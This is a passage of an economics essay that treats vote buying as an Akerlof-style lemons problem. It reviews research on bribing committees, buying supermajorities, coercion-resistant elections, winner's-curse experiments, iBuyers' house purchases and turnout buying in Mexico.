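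A random draw takes care of that. If the authority draws 50 real voters from five districts of equal size, each district supplies ten on average, but the actual number typically differs from ten by about three. That is slightly more variation than in the earlier car example, where the variation pushed the price needed for honesty above $700.

Pollsters often prefer to fix the number of people they draw from each district, because this makes a sample slightly more accurate. Here, fixing those numbers would give the buyer the figures she needs. The authority's staff also have to keep the figures secret, and a table of district totals is much easier to leak than a list of names.

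### Fake credentials

*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) proposes a related defence for internet voting that lets every voter produce his own lemons. A voter registers and receives a secret credential that he needs to vote, and he can also make fake ones. The system accepts votes cast with fake credentials, then removes them during the count without revealing which votes it removed. A voter under pressure can hand over a fake credential and later vote in private with the real one.

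Decoys go to people without a real vote in that election, whereas someone with a real vote can sell a worthless fake credential and still vote as he likes. Fake credentials also prevent the buyer from sorting districts by their totals. In a district with 40 registered voters, she knows there are 40 real credentials. If every voter sells her a fake and claims it is real, she receives 40 claims, the same number she would receive if they were all honest.

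The scheme depends on ordinary voters keeping track of which credential is real. Merino and colleagues tested this in *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), with 150 people in Boston who registered and voted in a mock election. Of the 120 who were offered fake credentials, 96 percent understood what they were for and 53 percent said they would create some in a real election. But 10 percent voted with a fake one by mistake. In a real election, their votes would not have counted, and nothing would have warned them.

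*TRIP* (Merino et al., 2025) describes a registration system in which a machine in a private booth prints real and fake credentials on paper. The voter can tell which is real from the order of the printing steps, which nobody outside the booth sees. He doesn't need to trust a special device at home, but he still has to remember which credential is real.

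## How a vote differs from a used car

Even without decoys, a vote buyer faces a lemons problem. A buyer who wants a proposal to pass gains nothing by buying votes from people who already support it, yet they are the most willing to sell. Gersbach and colleagues base their analogy between votes and used cars on this point. An opponent of the proposal wants V for his vote, partly because he cares about the outcome and partly because he dislikes voting against his own view. A supporter would give this buyer his vote for free, since she will use it as he would have. He is like the owner of a bad car, and if she offers $1,000 for a vote, he can pose as an opponent and collect the money.

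Electoral districts can serve as the towns, because polls show roughly how many people in each district oppose a proposal but not who they are. Suppose each of five districts has 23 opponents and 18 supporters. NO leads by 115 votes to 90, and the buyer has to switch 13 votes to win by 103 to 102. If every opponent wants $1,000 and she can recognise them, she pays $13,000. If she buys at random for $1,000 a vote, she needs to buy about 23 votes to get 13 from opponents, which costs $23,000. The basic Devil's Menu costs about $15,000 if she selects one district and buys from 13 of its opponents.

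Sorting saves a vote buyer less than it saved the buyer in the five towns, where three quarters of the cars were bad. In a majority vote, she needs to buy votes only if she is losing, which means that more than half of the voters are opponents. So even if she buys votes at random, she pays less than twice what she would pay if she could recognise her opponents. Polls also have margins of error, and the menu works badly when the count is wrong.

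### A price that depends on other sales

A good car is worth $1,000 to its owner no matter how many other owners sell. A vote affects the outcome only if it is pivotal, meaning it decides the result by itself. Suppose each of the 115 opponents would lose $1,000 if the proposal passed and cared about nothing else. While NO leads by 25 votes, no single vote can change the result, and an opponent who expects nobody else to sell would sell his for a dollar. After 12 sales, NO leads by 103 to 102. The next opponent to sell would defeat his own side, so he wants at least $1,000. Once he has sold, the proposal will pass anyway, so the remaining votes are again worth nothing.

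Casella and Turban (2014), in *Democracy Undone*, describe votes as worthless in themselves and say that their value depends on how many votes everyone else holds. Because this value jumps when a vote becomes pivotal, a market for votes typically has no price at which supply equals demand. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, therefore let traders choose at random and require supply and demand to match only on average. In their equilibrium, voters either sell their votes or try to buy a majority.

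In their discussion of collective decisions, Gersbach and colleagues assume that something outside the model fixes each voter's reservation price, and they acknowledge that this sidesteps the question of pivotality. They defend the assumption as reasonable in some settings, such as committees. Part of V does behave like the value of a car. If a voter dislikes voting against his conscience, or fears that his constituents will punish him for it, that part of V is the same whatever the other voters do.

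In a large election, scruples may be almost the only reason for an opponent not to sell his vote. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky point out in *Vote Buying* (2008) that relatively few unpredictable voters are enough to make a pivotal vote very unlikely. If 1,000 people vote at random, the chance that any other vote is pivotal is at most about 2.5 percent, so a voter who would lose $1,000 if the buyer's side won should value his vote at no more than $25. With a million random voters, he should value it at no more than 80 cents. An opponent with no scruples would then sell for a dollar, much like a supporter, and the buyer would have little reason to tell them apart.

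### When the buyer does not need to sort voters

A committee is too small for the buyer to rely on this, but she can get the same result by promising to reward pivotal votes differently from other votes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can make such promises can control a committee's decision at no cost.

Suppose a committee has 101 members, a proposal needs 51 votes, and each member would lose $1,000 if it passed. The buyer promises each member $1 for voting yes, or $1,001 if his yes vote is pivotal.

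| Yes votes among the other 100 members | Result for a member who votes no | Result for a member who votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | $0 | +$1 |
| Exactly 50 | $0 | −$1,000 + $1,001 = +$1 |
| 51 or more | −$1,000 | −$1,000 + $1 = −$999 |

In every row, a member is a dollar better off voting yes, so he votes yes whatever he expects the others to do. All 101 members vote yes, so no vote is pivotal. The buyer keeps her promises by paying $101, and the members lose $101,000 between them.

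She doesn't have to approach everyone. Dal Bó (2004), in an earlier version of *Bribing Voters*, notes that she only needs to make the offer to one more member than a majority. Nobody is pivotal with 52 yes votes either, and she pays $52.

The scheme also removes the lemons problem. If some members secretly support the proposal, the buyer can make everyone the same offer and pay supporters and opponents a dollar each. She pays no information rent because she never has to pay the $1,001. The scheme doesn't work for cars because the owner of a good car gives up something worth $1,000 whenever he sells, whatever the other owners do.

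She does need to convince the members that she could pay. If exactly 51 of them voted yes, all 51 votes would be pivotal and she would owe about $51,000.

The members can't protect themselves just by agreeing to vote no, because each would gain a dollar by breaking the agreement. A binding contract that fined yes voters and rewarded no voters would work, and Dal Bó suggests that political parties help enforce such deals. Gersbach and colleagues also see parties as a defence against the Devil's Menu, provided the parties are large and span regions.

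Requiring unanimity defeats Dal Bó's scheme because every yes vote is then pivotal, but it gives every member a veto over proposals that nearly everyone wants. Dal Bó therefore considers letting the committee switch to unanimity by a secret vote before it decides on the proposal. If any one member can force the switch, the buyer must compensate all 101 members in full. If the switch needs everyone's consent, she must compensate only one, for about $1,000.

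Buying the votes also costs more if members care how they vote. Suppose that voting yes costs an opponent $100 in bad conscience or lost support from his constituents, on top of the $1,000 he loses if the proposal passes. The buyer must then pay 52 opponents $101 each, or about $5,250. A supporter has no such cost, so he can profit by posing as an opponent, and the lemons problem returns.

Gersbach and colleagues distinguish their work from Dal Bó's by noting that their buyer wastes money mainly because she can't tell supporters from opponents. But the waste comes from the $100, not the $1,000, which she can cover with a promise she never has to keep. A menu of prices would therefore be useful mostly for voters who care a lot about how they vote.

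### Losses that only the voter knows

A promise that depends on how everyone else votes may be hard to explain quickly and discreetly, so suppose the buyer can offer only a fixed sum for a yes vote. If every member is known to lose $1,000, Dal Bó finds that the buyer must fully compensate a bare majority to be sure of winning, which costs about $51,000.

She may need much less if members don't know how much their colleagues stand to lose. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, give the example of a 2013 French law that barred members of parliament from holding a second elected office. More than 80 percent of them held one, but each member's loss would depend on his prospects of re-election.

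In their simplest example, a proposal needs two votes out of three. In dollar terms, each member's loss is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, and only he knows the amount. If the buyer bribes two members, both have to vote yes, so each knows his vote could decide the outcome. To be certain of both votes, she has to offer each member $1,000, or $2,000 in all.

If the buyer bribes all three members, a member's vote is pivotal only when exactly one of the other two votes yes. Suppose members vote yes if their loss is below some cutoff. With a cutoff of $667, each votes yes with probability 2/3, and the chance that exactly one of two does so is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. A member whose loss is exactly $667 then expects to lose 4/9 of that, or $296, by voting yes. No other cutoff gives a higher expected loss. If the buyer offers $297, a member at any cutoff would rather take the money,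 so all three vote yes and she pays $891.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff look for the cheapest bribes that make the proposal pass in every equilibrium. If passing in one equilibrium were enough, the buyer could offer everyone a few cents and hope that all of them accepted because they expected the others to. If the proposal needs m votes, they find that she should bribe at least 3m/2 − 1 members, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. For large m, 3m/2 − 1 is about 50 percent more than the number of votes required.

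The case in which all losses are nearly equal shows where the 50 percent comes from. Suppose the buyer bribes k members. They resist best if each accepts with a probability of about m/k, which gives a single vote the highest chance of being pivotal. That chance is inversely proportional to the spread in the number of acceptances, √(m(1 − m/k)). The total cost is therefore proportional to

k / √(m(1 − m/k)),

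which is lowest when k is 3m/2. Bribing more members makes each less likely to be pivotal, and so cheaper, but beyond that point the saving no longer covers the extra bribes.

When losses vary more, the buyer should bribe more members. If the losses are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, she should bribe everyone, and in the committee of 101, about $40 each is enough.

| Buyer's promise | Members bribed | Total cost |
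|---|---|---|
| $1 for a yes vote, $1,001 if it is pivotal | 52 | $52 |
| Fixed sum, private losses between $0 and $1,000 | 101 | About $4,000 |
| Fixed sum, every loss known to be $1,000 | 51 | About $51,000 |
| Any promise, unanimity required, every loss known to be $1,000 | 101 | About $101,000 |

In the car market, sellers earn a rent from their private information. In the vote, members don't know one another's losses, which makes it harder for them to resist the buyer together. The buyer gains from this even though she doesn't know the losses either.

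The result for nearly equal losses assumes that members with the same loss behave alike. Suppose three members are each known to lose $500. A bribe of just over $250 would win all three votes if they behaved alike. But if one accepts for certain and the other two refuse, each of those two knows his vote is pivotal and has no reason to accept. The cheapest sure way to win is then to pay two members $500 each. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that members can't resist this way when losses are spread evenly from zero, so the $4,000 figure still holds.

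### Harm to other voters

A car sale mainly affects the buyer and the seller, whereas a voter who sells a pivotal vote imposes a loss on everyone else on his side. In the committee of 101, a buyer who stood to gain $200 would spend $52 to pass a proposal that cost the members $101,000. By contrast, one person deciding alone would refuse any bribe smaller than his own loss. Dal Bó concludes that influence over a committee can be inefficient even when all its members agree and would have made the efficient choice if left alone.

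This changes how we should judge the buyer's success. In the five towns, a menu that got more good cars sold could do some good, but people may be better off when a scheme to buy votes fails.

One weakness of majority rule is that it ignores how strongly people feel. James Coleman, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in the 1960s that vote trading would let voters express this. A minority with a lot at stake could buy votes from a majority that hardly cared, and both would be better off.

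Casella and Turban examine this argument in a market where voters trade with each other and everyone knows which side has the majority. In their equilibrium, only the voter who cares most on each side tries to buy votes, and each wants enough to control the decision alone. Everyone else sells, so the result depends on two people, however many others stand to gain or lose.

When votes can be traded, the minority in a large electorate wins about half the time, even if it is only a tenth of the voters. Casella and Turban prove that voters as a whole do worse than they would without trade, and that the loss is larger when the minority is smaller. In a small group, trade may help if a few people care far more than the rest.

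Dekel and colleagues make a more limited defence. Ordinary voting isn't efficient either, since nobody has to consider how his vote affects others, and in their examples vote buying can raise or lower total welfare. Vote buying replaces voters' preferences with buyers' preferences. That would be harmless if each buyer valued winning in proportion to what her supporters stood to gain, but a company that wants a contract has no reason to value winning that way.

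### Rival buyers

Competing buyers would bid up the price of a bad car, but competition for votes need not raise the price at all.

Suppose two companies want opposite results in a vote of 101 people and take turns raising their offers for votes. Winning is worth $50,000 to one and $40,000 to the other. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, the company with more at stake offers $1 a vote and wins for $51. Its rival never bids, because if it offered $2, the stronger company, which can afford up to $980 a vote, would outbid it. The rival would then have to pay for the leftover votes, which would be no use to it.

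The result is very different if the companies can only promise money that they pay if they win. A losing bid then costs nothing, so the weaker company bids up to its limit. The winner has to promise about $40,000, adjusted for voters' initial preferences, and the money goes to voters near the middle. Voters therefore gain much more from campaign promises than from cash for votes.

This model assumes each side can answer the other's last offer. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, give the losing side one final chance to attack, and find that a buyer may save money by buying more votes than she needs. Suppose a legislature has 101 members with no views of their own, who vote no unless paid. A buyer needs 51 yes votes, and she has to make her majority cost more to break than the $10,000 a rival is willing to spend.

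| Votes bought | Votes the rival must win back | Price per vote | Buyer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | $10,000 | $510,000 |
| 60 | 10 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| 75 | 25 | $400 | $30,000 |
| 101 | 51 | $196 | $19,800 |

If she buys only a bare majority, the rival could spend his whole $10,000 on any one member, so she has to pay every member that much. Each extra vote she buys forces him to split his money among more members. Fehrler and Schneider (2019) explain in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* that she should also make all her members equally expensive to win back. If some were cheaper, the rival would go to them, and she would have wasted whatever extra she paid the others.

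If members dislike the proposal, she must weigh this saving against the cost of overcoming their dislike. Suppose each wants $500 just to vote yes. Her cheapest majority is then 82 members, who cost about $812 each, or $66,600 in all. Buying all 101 would cost about $70,300.

In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, Groseclose and Snyder (2000) admit an error in one of their original results, to which Jeffrey Banks had found a counterexample. Their corrected version requires the winner to leave some members of her coalition unbribed. The calculations above don't depend on this result.

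A rival can thus force the buyer to spend about twice the rival's budget or almost nothing, depending on who moves last. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2004), in an early draft of *Vote Buying*, explain the difference by noting that when bidding goes back and forth, a party outbid for one vote can spend the money on another, so neither side has to protect its whole majority at once.

According to Fehrler and Schneider, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman object that nothing stops two lobbies from approaching legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder reply that defenders of the status quo often do move last. Someone has to put together a majority for a new bill before anyone needs to attack it, and may have to hold that majority together over several sessions.

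### Delivery and enforcement

A car buyer can drive her purchase away, but when a vote is sold, at least one party usually has to trust the other. Parkes and colleagues observe that vote buying becomes possible when a voter can sell evidence of how he voted. Under a secret ballot he has no such evidence, so an opponent can take $1,001 and vote no. Opponents are then as eager to sell as supporters, and the buyer gets nothing from either.

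She could instead pay for the result, promising 51 of the committee's 101 members just over $1,000 each if the proposal passes. They would then want it to pass, and she wouldn't need to see their votes. Dal Bó calculates that this costs her the full losses of a majority, about $51,000 here. If some members were secret supporters, they would claim the money too, so she would again have a reason to sort supporters from opponents.

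The buyer could also offer a menu of payments that depend on the result of the vote. But in a large electorate, a seller's vote has almost no effect on whether he gets paid. If he dislikes voting yes, he can vote no and hope that the other sellers vote yes as promised.

Parliaments usually vote in public so that constituents can see what their representatives do, but this also shows a buyer how each member voted. Dal Bó works out when public voting is a mistake. Suppose three members each lose $1,000 if a bad proposal passes. If losing his seat would cost a member only another $100, bribing the committee costs about $300 when votes are public and $2,200 when they are secret. If losing his seat would cost him another $3,000, bribing the committee costs about $8,000 either way. In that case, public voting has the advantage that constituents can remove the members who took bribes and keep the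 rest.

This defence depends on constituents recognising a bad vote and wanting to punish it. A government can weaken the defence by promising the whole constituency a road or a hospital, because voters may then be glad that their representative changed sides.

The seller also has to trust the buyer, because no court will enforce an illegal promise. Dal Bó's answer is reputation. A large company that deals with one legislature after another over decades has a reason to pay what it owes, though reputation won't help someone who wants to win a single referendum.

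Dal Bó's buyer can make her offers in private. Each member does best to accept his own offer regardless of what the others have been promised, so he doesn't need to know about theirs. The Devil's Menu instead depends on published rules, which the police can also read.

A smart contract would remove the need to trust the buyer. But Gersbach and colleagues note that she must still be able to tie payment to each person's vote, and a program can't check a secret ballot any better than she can. The program could check the public codes in Chaum's random-sample elections, so that system needs decoys that a curtained polling booth doesn't.

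## What buyers have met in experiments, markets and elections

The buyer in the five towns knows that an offer of $500 would bring her only bad cars, but many people in her position don't realize this. Since the 1980s, economists have had volunteers play a version of Akerlof's problem for money, and most bid as if the seller's extra knowledge made no difference. These experiments test the reasoning that the schemes in earlier sections require of buyers, and often of sellers, but they don't test a menu of prices.

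### Bidding for a company

In a game that Samuelson and Bazerman described in 1985, a company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50 percent more to a bidder. Only the owner knows the value. The bidder makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it covers what the company is worth to him. This is Akerlof's market with one buyer and one seller. An accepted offer of up to 100 loses the bidder a quarter of its amount on average, so her best offer is zero.

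Charness and Levin (2007) report in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* that people typically offer between 50 and 75. Bidders asked to explain their offers tend to write that the company is worth 50 on average, and therefore 75 to them, so an offer of about 65 would give both sides a good profit. That would be true if the owner knew no more than the bidder. Because the owner knows more, a bidder whose offer of 65 is accepted loses about 16 on average, which economists call the winner's curse.

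A best offer of zero is awkward in an experiment, because it leaves bidders with nothing to do, and some may bid more out of boredom. Holt and Sherman (1994) used companies that were always worth something, and chose the ranges of values so that the same mistake would raise offers in one case and lower them in another. Their naive bidder makes this mistake by assuming that any company she gets is of average value, though she knows how often owners accept each offer.

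| Company's value to its owner | Best offer | Share of companies it buys | Naive offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | One third | 3.56 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | Half | 2.00 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | All | 0.81 |

The naive bidder makes two errors. She overrates the companies that a given offer attracts, which raises her offer, and she overlooks that a higher offer would attract better companies, which lowers it. The errors cancel when the best offer buys exactly half the companies.

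In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) compare these predictions with Holt and Sherman's data. People offered even more than the naive bidder would in the top row, even less in the bottom row, and close to 2.00 in the middle row. Boredom or a taste for gambling can't explain this pattern, since either would raise offers in every row. So a buyer who neglects adverse selection may overpay, but she may also offer too little and miss good purchases that a slightly higher price would have brought her.

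### The same mistake without a seller

One explanation is that bidders forget to put themselves in the owner's place. Charness and Levin tested this by removing the owner. Each participant saw 100 face-down cards on a screen, numbered from 0 to 99, then made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, she paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. Otherwise she paid and received nothing. Each of the 388 participants played 60 rounds, and most split them between this version and a simpler one.

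Buyers still overbid. Their average bid was between 29 and 39, depending on the instructions and the order of play. Fewer than 8 percent of bids were zero among people who began with this version and had only brief instructions. The share was 40 percent among those who had more detailed instructions and had already played the simpler version.

In the simpler version, half the cards showed 0 and the other half 99. The only sensible bids are 0, which is safe, and 99, which wins 49.50 or loses 99 with equal probability. Most people saw that bids in between were pointless. Between 30 and 59 percent of bids were zero, and many of the rest were 99. Participants often lost more money in this version than in the harder one with 100 different cards. A bid of 99 loses about 25 on average, while a naive bid of 68 in the harder version loses about 12.

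Charness and Levin then asked 86 other people to choose among four gambles with the same payoffs as four possible bids in versions with two card values, and 69 chose the best one. People could compare the gambles when they saw them written out, but many could not work out which gamble a bid amounted to. Charness and Levin call this a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning reasoning about what would be true if a future event happened, such as a bid being accepted.

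A large buyer can overcome this problem by having someone write out the results of each possible offer beforehand, but her sellers may have no such help. Under the Devil's Menu, the owner of a bad car must also reason contingently. He has to consider the case in which his town ties with others and realise that withdrawing his false claim would break the tie. The menu works only if a whole town gets this right.

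### Seeing a refusal and imagining one

Some people understand that another person's choice contains information but fail to use it until they see the choice. Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, separates them from people who miss the information altogether. A computer and a participant are offered the same barrel of ten apples, which is equally likely to be all good or to contain some bad ones. Each draws an apple, checks it and puts it back. The computer chooses first and takes the barrel unless its apple was bad. The participant can therefore get the barrel only if the computer drew a bad apple, and should always refuse it.

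Louis had 97 students in Zurich play 40 rounds. Students who had drawn a good apple refused the barrel only 31 percent of the time when they had to decide at the same time as the computer. When they had just seen the computer refuse it, they refused it 60 percent of the time.

In some rounds, participants could pay a small fee to see the computer's choice first. Louis used these rounds to find out why people did better after seeing a refusal. About a third of the participants improved in this way, and their willingness to pay suggested that they already knew the computer's choice was informative. They had not thought through the one case in which their own decision mattered. The others were split evenly between people who usually got both versions right and people who usually got both wrong. In a statistical model fitted to the same data, however, most participants ignore the information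 in the computer's choice.

A buyer who posts a menu faces the harder version of this task, because she has to set her prices before any owner makes a claim and then keep to them. In the theory, this commitment is an advantage, but it also takes away the feedback that helped a third of these students.

### What practice teaches

Cosma and Panaccione (2026), in *The Archer in the Mist*, study the company game with human sellers. In their experiment, 188 buyers in Jena met a randomly chosen seller in each of 30 rounds. The company was worth between 5 and 95 to the buyer and a percentage of that to the seller. Both knew the percentage, which changed from round to round.

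The best offer depends on whether that percentage is above or below 50, the same threshold as the multiple of 2 in Akerlof's market. If the seller values the company at 30 percent of what it is worth to the buyer, the buyer should offer about 30, enough to buy even the best company. At 70 percent, the buyer should offer nothing. Real buyers' average offers instead rose steadily with the percentage, so they mostly offered too little when buying was worthwhile and too much when it wasn't.

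Buyers responded to the result of their last offer. After a refusal, 50 percent raised their next offer and 31 percent lowered it. After an acceptance, 52 percent lowered it and 37 percent raised it. Cosma and Panaccione compare this to an archer who misses to the left and then aims further to the right. That works for a fixed target, but here the value of the company changes every round. Even when the best offer is zero, an acceptance seems a reason to offer less and a refusal a reason to offer more, so a buyer can keep adjusting without getting closer to the best offer. In the 100-card version, Charness and Levin's participants also raised and lowered their bids about equally often, and their results hardly improved over 30 rounds.

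Other evidence on learning is more encouraging. *Information and Investor Behavior in the Acquiring-a-Company Game* (Shi, Wu and Wu, 2025) reports a 40-round experiment in which offers moved sharply towards the best one during the first 20 rounds, whether or not bidders knew the odds. Those who didn't know the odds started with higher offers.

Progress is slower in auctions. Avery and Kagel (1997) auctioned a prize worth the sum of two numbers, each between 1 and 4. There were two bidders, and each saw one of the numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. In the standard equilibrium, each bids twice her own number, so someone who sees a 1 bids 2. If she assumes the other number is average, 2.50, she bids 3.50. According to the bidding patterns that Cohen and Li quote from the study, beginners who saw a 1 bid about 3.77 and experienced bidders about 3.33.

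Experience in a trade may not help bidders. In an experiment Cohen and Li describe, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their jobs, did no better than students. The managers may have relied at work on rules of thumb suited to their industry, which they didn't apply in the laboratory.

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can make the same mistake. *LLM Bidders* tested them in auctions where the prize was worth the same to every bidder but none of them knew its exact value.

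*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that winning LLM bidders lost money on average when they paid their own bids. The average loss grew from 2.54 with four bidders to 5.55 with seven, because a bid that beats six others is more likely to be an overestimate than one that beats three. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

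### When each refusal depends on the next

Some schemes require several people to reason about one another in a chain. One example is Stapenhurst and Clausen's scheme to stop a developer from bribing an auditor. Søvik (2009) tested a similar chain with a bet between two players, which Cohen and Li analyse. In the bet, one of four equally likely states occurs, and each player gets only partial information about which one.

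| State | Result of the bet for player 1 | What player 1 knows | What player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wins 32 | A or B | A |
| B | Loses 28 | A or B | B or C |
| C | Wins 20 | C or D | B or C |
| D | Loses 16 | C or D | D |

Each player wins what the other loses. The bet takes place only if both agree, and otherwise each gets 1. The bet looks attractive to everyone except a player 2 who knows that the state is A. For instance, a player 1 who knows that the state is A or B would win 2 on average if the other player always agreed.

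But player 2 refuses in state A, so if player 1 accepts, the bet can only happen in state B, where he loses 28. He should therefore refuse. If player 2 knows that the state is B or C, the bet can then only happen in C, where she loses 20, so she should refuse too. By the same logic, player 1 should refuse when he knows that the state is C or D. Only a player 2 who knows that the state is D is still willing to bet, and player 1 will not bet with her.

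In the experiment, a substantial share of players agreed to bet at every step where, by the chain of reasoning, they should have refused. The share halved in later rounds among those who knew that the state was A or B. People therefore partly learned the first step of the chain, but a scheme that runs only once can't rely on such learning. A developer and an auditor with millions at stake would probably think harder than students in a laboratory, or pay someone to do it for them, but the owner of a used car has less reason to.

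### Companies that buy houses

Since 2014, several American companies, called iBuyers, have offered to buy houses within hours at prices set by an algorithm. They then resell the houses on the ordinary market. They resemble the large buyer in a lemons market, since an owner knows about the noisy neighbours or the damp cellar and the algorithm doesn't. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) uses data to show how the companies cope with this disadvantage.

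Owners who sell to iBuyers give up money for a faster sale. A listed house takes about 90 days to sell in these markets. iBuyers pay about 3.6 percent less than other buyers do for similar houses in the same area at the same time, or about $9,000 less on an average house, and charge fees at least as high as an estate agent's. Their share of sales in Phoenix, Arizona, still grew from under 1 percent in 2015 to about 6 percent in 2018.

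The discount gives the companies only a little protection against pricing errors. Suppose a house is worth $250,000 and its owner, who knows this, would accept $9,000 less for a quick sale. The algorithm is equally likely to value the house 5 percent too high or 5 percent too low, and the company offers 3.6 percent less than the algorithm's figure. If the figure is too low, the offer is about $229,000 and the owner refuses. If it is too high, the offer is about $253,000 and the owner accepts. The algorithm's estimates are right on average, but the company loses about $3,000 on every house it buys.

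In the model that Buchak and colleagues fitted to the market, an iBuyer's share would fall from about 5 percent of sales to just over 1 percent if it couldn't tell good houses from bad ones except by their listed features. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the paper's four authors, writes for Columbia Business School that an error just above 5 percent of a home's value can attract the problem houses and make an iBuyer's market share collapse.

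The companies respond by avoiding houses whose value depends heavily on things they can't observe. Features that an algorithm can record, together with location and date, explain more than 80 percent of the variation in the prices of houses that iBuyers trade, compared with 68 percent for other houses. Even in cities where they are active, iBuyers buy none of the 25 percent of houses that are hardest to price from these data. Among the houses they do buy, they earn the lowest returns on those that are harder to price, as adverse selection would predict.

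iBuyers also avoid houses that sell slowly, although their owners would gain the most from a quick sale. An empty house costs money to maintain, so a company that expects to hold it for months has to offer less. Owners of sound houses are the first to refuse the lower offer, which leaves the company with a worse mix of houses. Buchak and colleagues find that even perfect pricing would bring iBuyers only about 20 percent of sales. A buyer with perfect information who took as long as an ordinary sale would get almost none, so iBuyers can't solve the problem by taking the time to inspect everything.

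By these standards, Akerlof's example of used cars was one of the easier markets. Buchak and colleagues suggest in a later summary that dealers have long been more common for cars than for houses partly because cars are more alike and easier to price.

### Zillow's exit

The property website Zillow stopped buying houses in November 2021. Piskorski puts its losses at nearly $900 million and adds that Redfin, another property company, closed its own programme in 2022. According to an article from Stanford's business school, Zillow's chief executive blamed volatility, but Amit Seru, who wrote the study with Buchak, Matvos and Piskorski, was not surprised by the failure.

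The companies' refusal to buy hard-to-price houses is stronger evidence of adverse selection than their losses are, because it already appears in data that end in 2018, about three years before Zillow gave up. A company that misjudges where house prices are heading can lose money on every house it owns, good or bad, so the size of its loss doesn't show how much came from hidden defects.

### A quick sale or a better price

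iBuyers don't post a menu, but their arrival gave homeowners a choice between a lower price now and a higher price later. In theory, such a choice can separate good items from bad ones if the owners of bad items are in more of a hurry.

Buchak and colleagues find that the choice separates owners mainly by how urgently they need to move. In their model, almost everyone who sells to an iBuyer is impatient, and the data support this, since these sellers are more likely than others to leave the area afterwards. Someone who has to start a new job in another city may own a sound house. The company therefore gets some sound houses at a discount, but it learns little about a house from the owner's choice. A delay works as a test of quality only when owners are in a hurry because their houses have defects.

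### Supporters who might stay at home

A vote buyer gains nothing by paying supporters who will vote anyway, but paying those who might stay at home can be well worth it. Political scientists call this turnout buying and distinguish it from paying opponents to switch.

*Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* (Ascencio and Chang, 2024) models a candidate who pays in advance and may be able to see how people vote and punish those who break the deal. Once a voter has taken the money, only the threat of punishment can affect what he does.

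| Voter | What he does if nobody pays him | Smallest penalty that makes him vote for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm supporter, gains $20 from voting for her | Votes for her | None needed |
| Lukewarm supporter, gains $5 | Stays at home | $5 |
| Lukewarm opponent, loses $5 | Stays at home | $15 |
| Firm opponent, loses $20 and would gain $20 from voting for her rival | Votes for her rival | $40 |

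The firm supporter is now the only lemon, since paying him changes nothing. Ascencio and Chang conclude that a candidate who can't threaten a large penalty should concentrate on lukewarm supporters. But each of them adds only one vote to her side, while an opponent who switches also takes one from the other side. In the earlier example where NO led by 115 votes to 90, she would have to bring out 26 supporters to match the effect of switching 13 opponents.

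Turnout is also easier to check than a vote, because a secret ballot hides only how someone voted. The buyer still has to find out who would have come anyway. Several of the explanations that Ascencio and Chang collect from earlier research concern brokers, the local agents who hand out money and gifts for a party. Parties may know a lot about voters' preferences, incomes and social ties, and can use this knowledge to choose whom to pay. A party with this knowledge has less need of a menu, because it already knows much of what the menu would reveal. Other researchers have proposed that brokers use detailed local election results to enforce the deal. Like the Devil's Menu, this rewards or punishes people for what their group does.

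### An offer as a warning

A secret ballot should let a voter who opposes the buyer's candidate take the money and vote as he likes. He might not if he doubts that the ballot is secret, and the offer itself can make him doubt it, because he may reason that nobody would pay for a vote without some way of checking it.

Survey data fit this idea. In a 2012 Mexican survey, Ascencio and Chang estimate that 74 percent of people who had received no offer agreed completely that their vote was always secret, compared with 64 percent of those who had received one. But brokers may approach people who already doubt that their vote is secret. To rule this out, Ascencio and Chang asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election. They told half of them, chosen at random, that a broker for the rival candidate had offered them goods, and the other half that they had received no such offer. Asked whether the broker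 could find out how they voted, 34 percent of those with an offer and 40 percent of those without one answered "not likely at all". The share answering "very likely" was 16 percent with an offer and 12 percent without.

These differences are modest, and participants only imagined an offer, so they might respond differently to a real one. The idea also wasn't new to them. Ascencio and Chang cite a 2020 national survey in which 79 percent of respondents called vote buying common in Mexico.

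The effects were much larger in a laboratory experiment with 70 students in Abu Dhabi, who took turns as candidate and voter. The candidate had a 40 percent chance of being able to see the vote and punish the voter, and only the candidate knew whether he could. Candidates who could see and punish offered money about 64 percent of the time, and the others about 18 percent. The estimated probability that a voter chose the candidate was 63 percent after an offer and 6 percent without one.

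At those rates, about 70 percent of the offers came from candidates who could see the vote. Participants' estimates averaged 75 percent, which was fairly accurate. The inference would be less reliable in a real election. If an offer alone is enough to win votes, candidates who can't see the vote have reason to make offers too, and the more of them do, the less an offer reveals. The experiment was also designed so that some candidates could punish voters, which a properly run secret ballot is meant to prevent.

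The claim that a secret ballot makes opponents as eager to sell their votes as supporters depends on opponents believing that the ballot is secret. An opponent who thinks the buyer may see his vote still wants compensation for voting against his own side, so the buyer has a reason to tell him apart from her supporters. The lemons problem among voters therefore depends partly on whether they believe their votes are secret, even if they are wrong.

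### Who takes the money

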